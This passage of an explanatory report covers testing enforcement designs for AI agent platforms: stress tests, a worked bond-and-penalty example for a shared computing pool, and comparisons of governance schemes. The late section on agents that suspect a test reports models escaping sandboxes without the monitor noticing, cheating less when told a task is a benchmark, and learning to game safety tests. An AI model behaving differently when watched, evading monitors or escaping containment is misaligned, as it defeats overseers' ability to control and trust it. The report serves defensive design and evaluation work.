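People who never deal with the agents have even less leverage. No agent loses business by ignoring the neighbours of a noisy data centre, just as none does by ignoring the whales in the harbour. A platform could let a residents' group or a conservation charity file complaints in the common registry, with the same penalties as for fraud, but agents would still have little reason of their own to defend these protections. For serious harm to outsiders, a designer should therefore block the act in software where possible, and keep a human court with jurisdiction over the agents' owners.

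## Testing a design before relying on it

A design that seems sound in theory can fail as soon as someone tries to beat it. A designer can find many of these failures with little effort by running the platform with test agents and breaking the rules on purpose.

Each test compares two runs that differ in only one respect. In a test of a single violator, for example, the same agent keeps the rule in one run and breaks it in the other. If the agent earns more by breaking the rule, the design has failed, even if every agent behaved well in the first run.

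| What to change | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| One agent breaks the rule | Its earnings, compared with the run in which it complied | It earns more, or other agents start to copy it |
| A group breaks the rule together, growing from two agents to four, eight and so on | The smallest group that profits | One owner could run that many agents, or a few owners could easily agree |
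| The enforcer stops working or turns corrupt | How many agents act on a breach, and what the violator or enforcer loses | Everyone carries on as before, and the violator or enforcer comes out ahead |
| Breaches become more profitable, or honest work less so | The point at which breaking the rule starts to pay | An ordinary bad month could reach that point |
| A punished agent returns under a new name | What it costs the agent to regain its old position | It costs less than the agent gained from the breach |
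| The agents have different developers and owners | All the results above, separately for each group | A good average hides a group that never reports breaches, or that others wrongly accuse |

Only the enforcer test shows whether a rule enforces itself, because in the other tests an honest operator or a working program may be doing all the enforcement. The designer switches off the enforcer, tells the agents, and then has one of them break the rule. The designer tells the agents because they might otherwise keep obeying for fear of a fine that nobody will collect.

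The test also needs an agent that breaks the rules, because a group that keeps cooperating without fines, as some of the students in DeCaro and colleagues' study did, may be acting out of habit and have no way to stop a cheat.

The designer should test for a corrupt enforcer in a separate run, in which the operator expels an honest agent, spares a favoured cheat or keeps a bond it should return, and count how many agents leave. A rule that fails this test may still be useful, but the designer should treat it as dependent on the operator and put more effort into auditing the operator.

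### A shared computing pool

Suppose 100 agents share a pool of computing power. Each has a quota, pays a fee of 0.1 per period and has posted a bond of 2 units with the operator. An agent that exceeds its quota gains 1 unit. The operator publishes a usage log, so any agent can check the others and report a breach. If a program called the verifier upholds the report, the violator loses its bond and its place in the pool. The violator could join a similar pool nearby, so only the loss of the bond deters it.

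A lone violator gains 1 from a breach and loses 2 if caught, so the other agents must catch more than half of all breaches to deter it. They will look for breaches only if they expect to profit from reporting them. Examining the log and filing a report costs 0.5, and an upheld report earns 1 from the forfeited bond, so honest reporting is profitable only if the verifier upholds more than half of such reports.

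Agents can also profit from false reports. Suppose removing a rival is worth 3 to an agent because it frees capacity at busy times, and the verifier wrongly upholds 20% of false reports. A false report then earns an average of 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 0.8 and costs 0.5. If the operator charges a penalty F for each rejected report, a false report costs an additional 0.8F on average, so it is unprofitable once F is above 0.375.

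If the operator sets the penalty at 0.4, honest agents need the verifier to uphold at least 64% of their reports instead of 50%, because they also incur the penalty when it wrongly rejects a report. If the verifier upholds 80%, an honest report still earns 0.22 on average. The agents then have to report at least five in eight breaches to deter a violator, because the verifier wrongly rejects the other 20% of their reports.

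The penalty does not deter a small group acting together. Suppose three agents would each gain 3 if the same rival disappeared. Only one of them has to file a report, which has a 20% chance of winning the group 9 plus the reward. That chance is worth 2 to the group. The penalty would have to be above 1.875 to deter them. It would have to be above 1.125 for two agents and above 2.625 for four, which is more than the reporter's whole bond.

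A higher penalty also discourages honest reports. With a verifier that upholds 80% of true reports, honest agents stop reporting once the penalty passes 1.5, so no penalty can deter a group of three without also stopping honest reports. A verifier that wrongly upheld only 5% of false reports would help more, because the original penalty of 0.4 would then deter groups of up to five.

### When the operator keeps the bonds

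The operator collects 10 units in fees each period, and at δ = 0.9 its future fees are worth 90 today. It also holds 200 units in bonds. If it stole the bonds, it would gain 110 even if every agent then left at once, so the design fails.

Capping bonds below 0.9 each would bring the total below 90. But not every agent will leave. Suppose one owner runs 60 of the agents, and the operator promises to return that owner's bonds and add a discount. If the other 40 agents leave, the operator loses only 36 in future fees but can still steal 80 in bonds from them. It would be tempted to do so unless their bonds were below 0.9 each. If the operator took all 100 bonds and only 40 agents left, the cap would have to be below 0.36 each.

 

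Bonds of that size no longer protect the pool. A violator gains 1 unit, so a bond must be at least 1 unit to deter it, even if every violation is detected. Any bond large enough to deter the agents is therefore too large to leave with the operator.

Someone else therefore has to hold the money, and that party's incentives need testing too. At the same discount factor, a bank holding 200 units should stand to lose at least 22.2 units of income per period if it steals them. If two of three key holders must approve each payment, any two should together stand to lose at least that much.

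Moving the bonds stops the theft but doesn't make the quota self-enforcing. With the verifier switched off, a violator gains 1 unit every period. The other agents can see this in the log, but they don't trade with the violator, so they have nothing to withhold from it.

The designer could require 67 of the other 99 agents to sign for each agent's next allocation. The agents could then refuse to sign, at no loss to themselves, and so shut out a violator without the operator's help. But any 33 of them could also shut out an honest agent and use its share. A repair that passes one test can fail another, so the designer has to rerun all the tests after each change.

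The remaining tests reveal smaller problems. If a shortage makes stolen computing worth more than 2 units, a bond of 2 won't deter theft even if every theft is detected. Violators that return under new names do little harm, because they have still lost their old bonds. But an agent that withdraws its bond before anyone reports its violation loses nothing, so the custodian should hold each bond until the reporting period ends.

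When agents run on different models, an average can hide a rule's failure among some of them. Suppose the population is split evenly between two models, and the verifier upholds 95% of true reports from agents on the first but only 60% from agents on the second. The average of 77.5% is above the 64% that honest reporters need. But agents on the second model lose money by reporting, so they stop, and breaches that only they would have noticed go unpunished.

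### How the main designs compare

The same questions can be put to the designs described in earlier sections.

| Design | Who detects | Who punishes | What corruption would allow | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule graph in *Institutional AI* | A program that reads market figures | A second program, through fines and suspensions | Fines for innocent firms or none for colluding ones, which the firms could not stop | 90 simulated runs per regime, with two firms in each |
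| Reputation-weighted reports, from Ye and Steinhardt | Other agents, with a small model checking their reports | The platform, by removing agents | Removal of any agent the platform chose | Three simulated settings and four kinds of bad agent, but no attacks on the checking model |
| AgentCity, from Ruan and Zhang | Software and an agent that gathers evidence | Human judges, who can take owners' deposits | Five bribed judges out of seven could protect one another | Small pilots with five agents |
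| Attestation by secure hardware | A chip that identifies the program it is running | Buyers, who refuse to deal | False statements by anyone with the manufacturer's keys | Working hardware, but mostly a proposal for deals between agents |
| Laws that agents write as programs | Software | The same software | Misleading ballots, or laws that run differently from what agents approved | Eight models in groups of five on simulated lakes |
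| Buyers' boycott with public rulings | Buyers, guided by a public body | Buyers | Biased rulings, until the buyers agreed on a replacement | A mathematical model and historical cases |

The boycott comes closest to passing the enforcer test because its participants do the punishing, but the evidence for it comes from mathematics and history. The first two designs have much more evidence from experiments with AI agents, but both would fail the test because a central party does the punishing.

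AgentCity has a partial safeguard against judges who do nothing. Software can freeze suspicious work without their approval, and agents that perform badly get less work as their reputations fall. These measures might contain a problem while the judges are absent, but an attacker who controlled the software could also freeze honest work.

### How many runs are enough?

Surviving a handful of trials proves very little. If a design survives all of n independent runs, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

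1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a design never fails in testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 45% after five runs, the number Rehm gave each model in each condition of the lake experiment. The bound is about 3.3% after 90 runs, and getting it below 1% takes about 300.

Even 300 runs may miss a weakness if the same model plays every attacker. Ye and Steinhardt found that adding competitors did not lead to more false reports, and they offer two possible explanations. False reporting may benefit an agent however many rivals it has, or the models may not have been sophisticated enough to adjust to the competition. If the second explanation is right, a stronger model could find attacks that never appeared in the trials. The designer should therefore use the strongest models available as attackers, reward them for breaking the design, and let human testers try as well.

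### Good behaviour without a norm

A group may also behave well for reasons that won't last. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that agents may contribute to a shared pot because they imitate one another, because contributing earns them better treatment, or because they share an expectation that members should contribute. The contributions can look identical in all three cases.

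In one experiment, twelve agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, every agent privately answered what a typical contribution was and what a socially acceptable one would be. Their answers became more alike over time, but they agreed more closely on the typical contribution than on the acceptable one.

Asking agents about their expectations changed the results. Each agent saw its previous answers before its next decision, which raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model. Without the questions, letting agents talk raised contributions in GPT-4o-mini and Llama. With the questions, talking did not reliably raise contributions in any of the four models. A designer who measured expectations in every trial could therefore wrongly conclude that discussion was useless, so some runs should omit the questions.

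Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the group's. Within five rounds the newcomers and the others had moved closer together. The gap almost disappeared when the newcomers arrived at round 20, but some of it remained when they arrived at round 10. This suggests an established pattern is harder to disturb. However, the newcomers were fairly easy to win over, and a cheat instructed to maximise its own payoff might never change. The models were also small and old by the standards of December 2026.

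A designer can distinguish the three explanations by changing one condition at a time. Imitators should contribute less after seeing a planted agent contribute nothing without being penalized. Agents that contribute to get better treatment should stop once they know the game is ending. If agents share a norm, some should object to the planted agent or refuse to work with it, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

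### Results that come from the environment

Sometimes the simulated world prevents breaches whatever the agents try. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) studied this in a simulated mining settlement where a central ledger accepted or rejected every action. They interrupted the agents' programs mid-task, replaced simple programmed agents with a language model, and fed agents false information. Throughout, the ledger kept a single history, rejected invalid actions with a reason, and never accepted the same work twice.

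In one experiment, agents were told about a batch of goods that had never existed. Those set to trust the source made roughly 900 attempts per run to act on this information. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts, so anyone who checked only the accepted actions would have seen nothing wrong with the agents' behavior.

Having no successful breaches is a good result for a rule that software can enforce. But it gives no evidence that agents would keep the rule, or punish others for breaking it, if the software stopped enforcing it. A designer can check whether the agents are responsible for the result by replacing them with very simple programs. If there are still no successful breaches, the environment is probably responsible.

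A safeguard may also have an unbroken record because nothing challenged it. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have finished a task, and every claim was true. Marsden and colleagues therefore say that the ban on false claims held, but they did not test it under load. The designer of an agent platform should count how often agents try to break each rule, as well as how often they succeed.

### A corrupted enforcer that looks healthy

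Marsden and colleagues also tampered with the evidence that the settlement's tribunal used. Saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, and the tribunal had to decide why the faces collapsed days later. It inspected a collapse closely if the warning signs had appeared suddenly. To tell whether they had, it needed a record of the readings that the warnings had replaced.

When the researchers deleted at least half of these records, the tribunal blamed the wrong cause or person in 39 of 102 cases, up from 4. It still reached as many verdicts as before, leaving 28 cases unexplained both times, and one indicator of whether verdicts had sufficient grounds even improved. The only clear sign of trouble was that the tribunal no longer classified any warnings as sudden.

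An operator that tracks only how many cases its verifier decides could miss the same kind of failure. The designer should plant cases with known answers and count the wrongful convictions. It also helps to check each step that leads to a verdict, for example by confirming that the verifier still opens the usage log.

Weak evidence should lead to fewer convictions. In another experiment, the researchers removed all physical evidence of sabotage. A tribunal that could still consult the inhabitants' beliefs made 60 false attributions in 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it made none and left every case unexplained. But when the researchers added truthful eyewitnesses, whose beliefs came from what they had seen, the tribunal correctly named 16 saboteurs and never named an innocent person on a witness's evidence. A platform's verifier should therefore give more weight to what a reporting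 agent saw than to what it suspects.

None of the agents in these experiments was trying to get around the ledger. The ledger withstood confused and misinformed agents, which is easier than withstanding a capable agent with a reason to defeat it.

### Agents that suspect a test

A capable agent may also behave differently if it thinks it is in a trial. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

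凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures from two tests. In 96% of runs of the first, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In the second, models tried to escape a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

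An agent that suspects it is being tested may follow a rule during the trial and then break it in the real market. A capable agent may also commit breaches that a monitor misses, so the count of breaches should come from the simulation's own records where possible.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

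But suspicion does not always make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse on decisions in safety tests than on similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. This may explain why the line in peralice's experiment, which told the model what the benchmark measured, had such a large effect.

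Using models from other developers won't avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research in which Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A designer can estimate how much knowing about a trial changes agents' behavior by running each test three times: once with no mention of a trial, once with its true purpose stated and once with a false purpose stated. If the number of breaches varies a lot between runs, the simulation is a poor guide to the market. Copying real orders, prices and delays into the trial also helps, because it gives agents fewer clues that they are being tested.

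The next step is a small live market with real owners, low limits on orders and staged breaches that the owners have agreed to. The platform can raise the limits while agents report and refuse to deal about as often as they did in the simulation. But a small market can't test temptations that grow with its size. With five agents in the computing pool, the operator would hold only 10 units in bonds, and an operator hoping to attract another 95 agents would have good reason not to take those bonds. The designer has to calculate in advance what that operator could gain once it holds 200 units.
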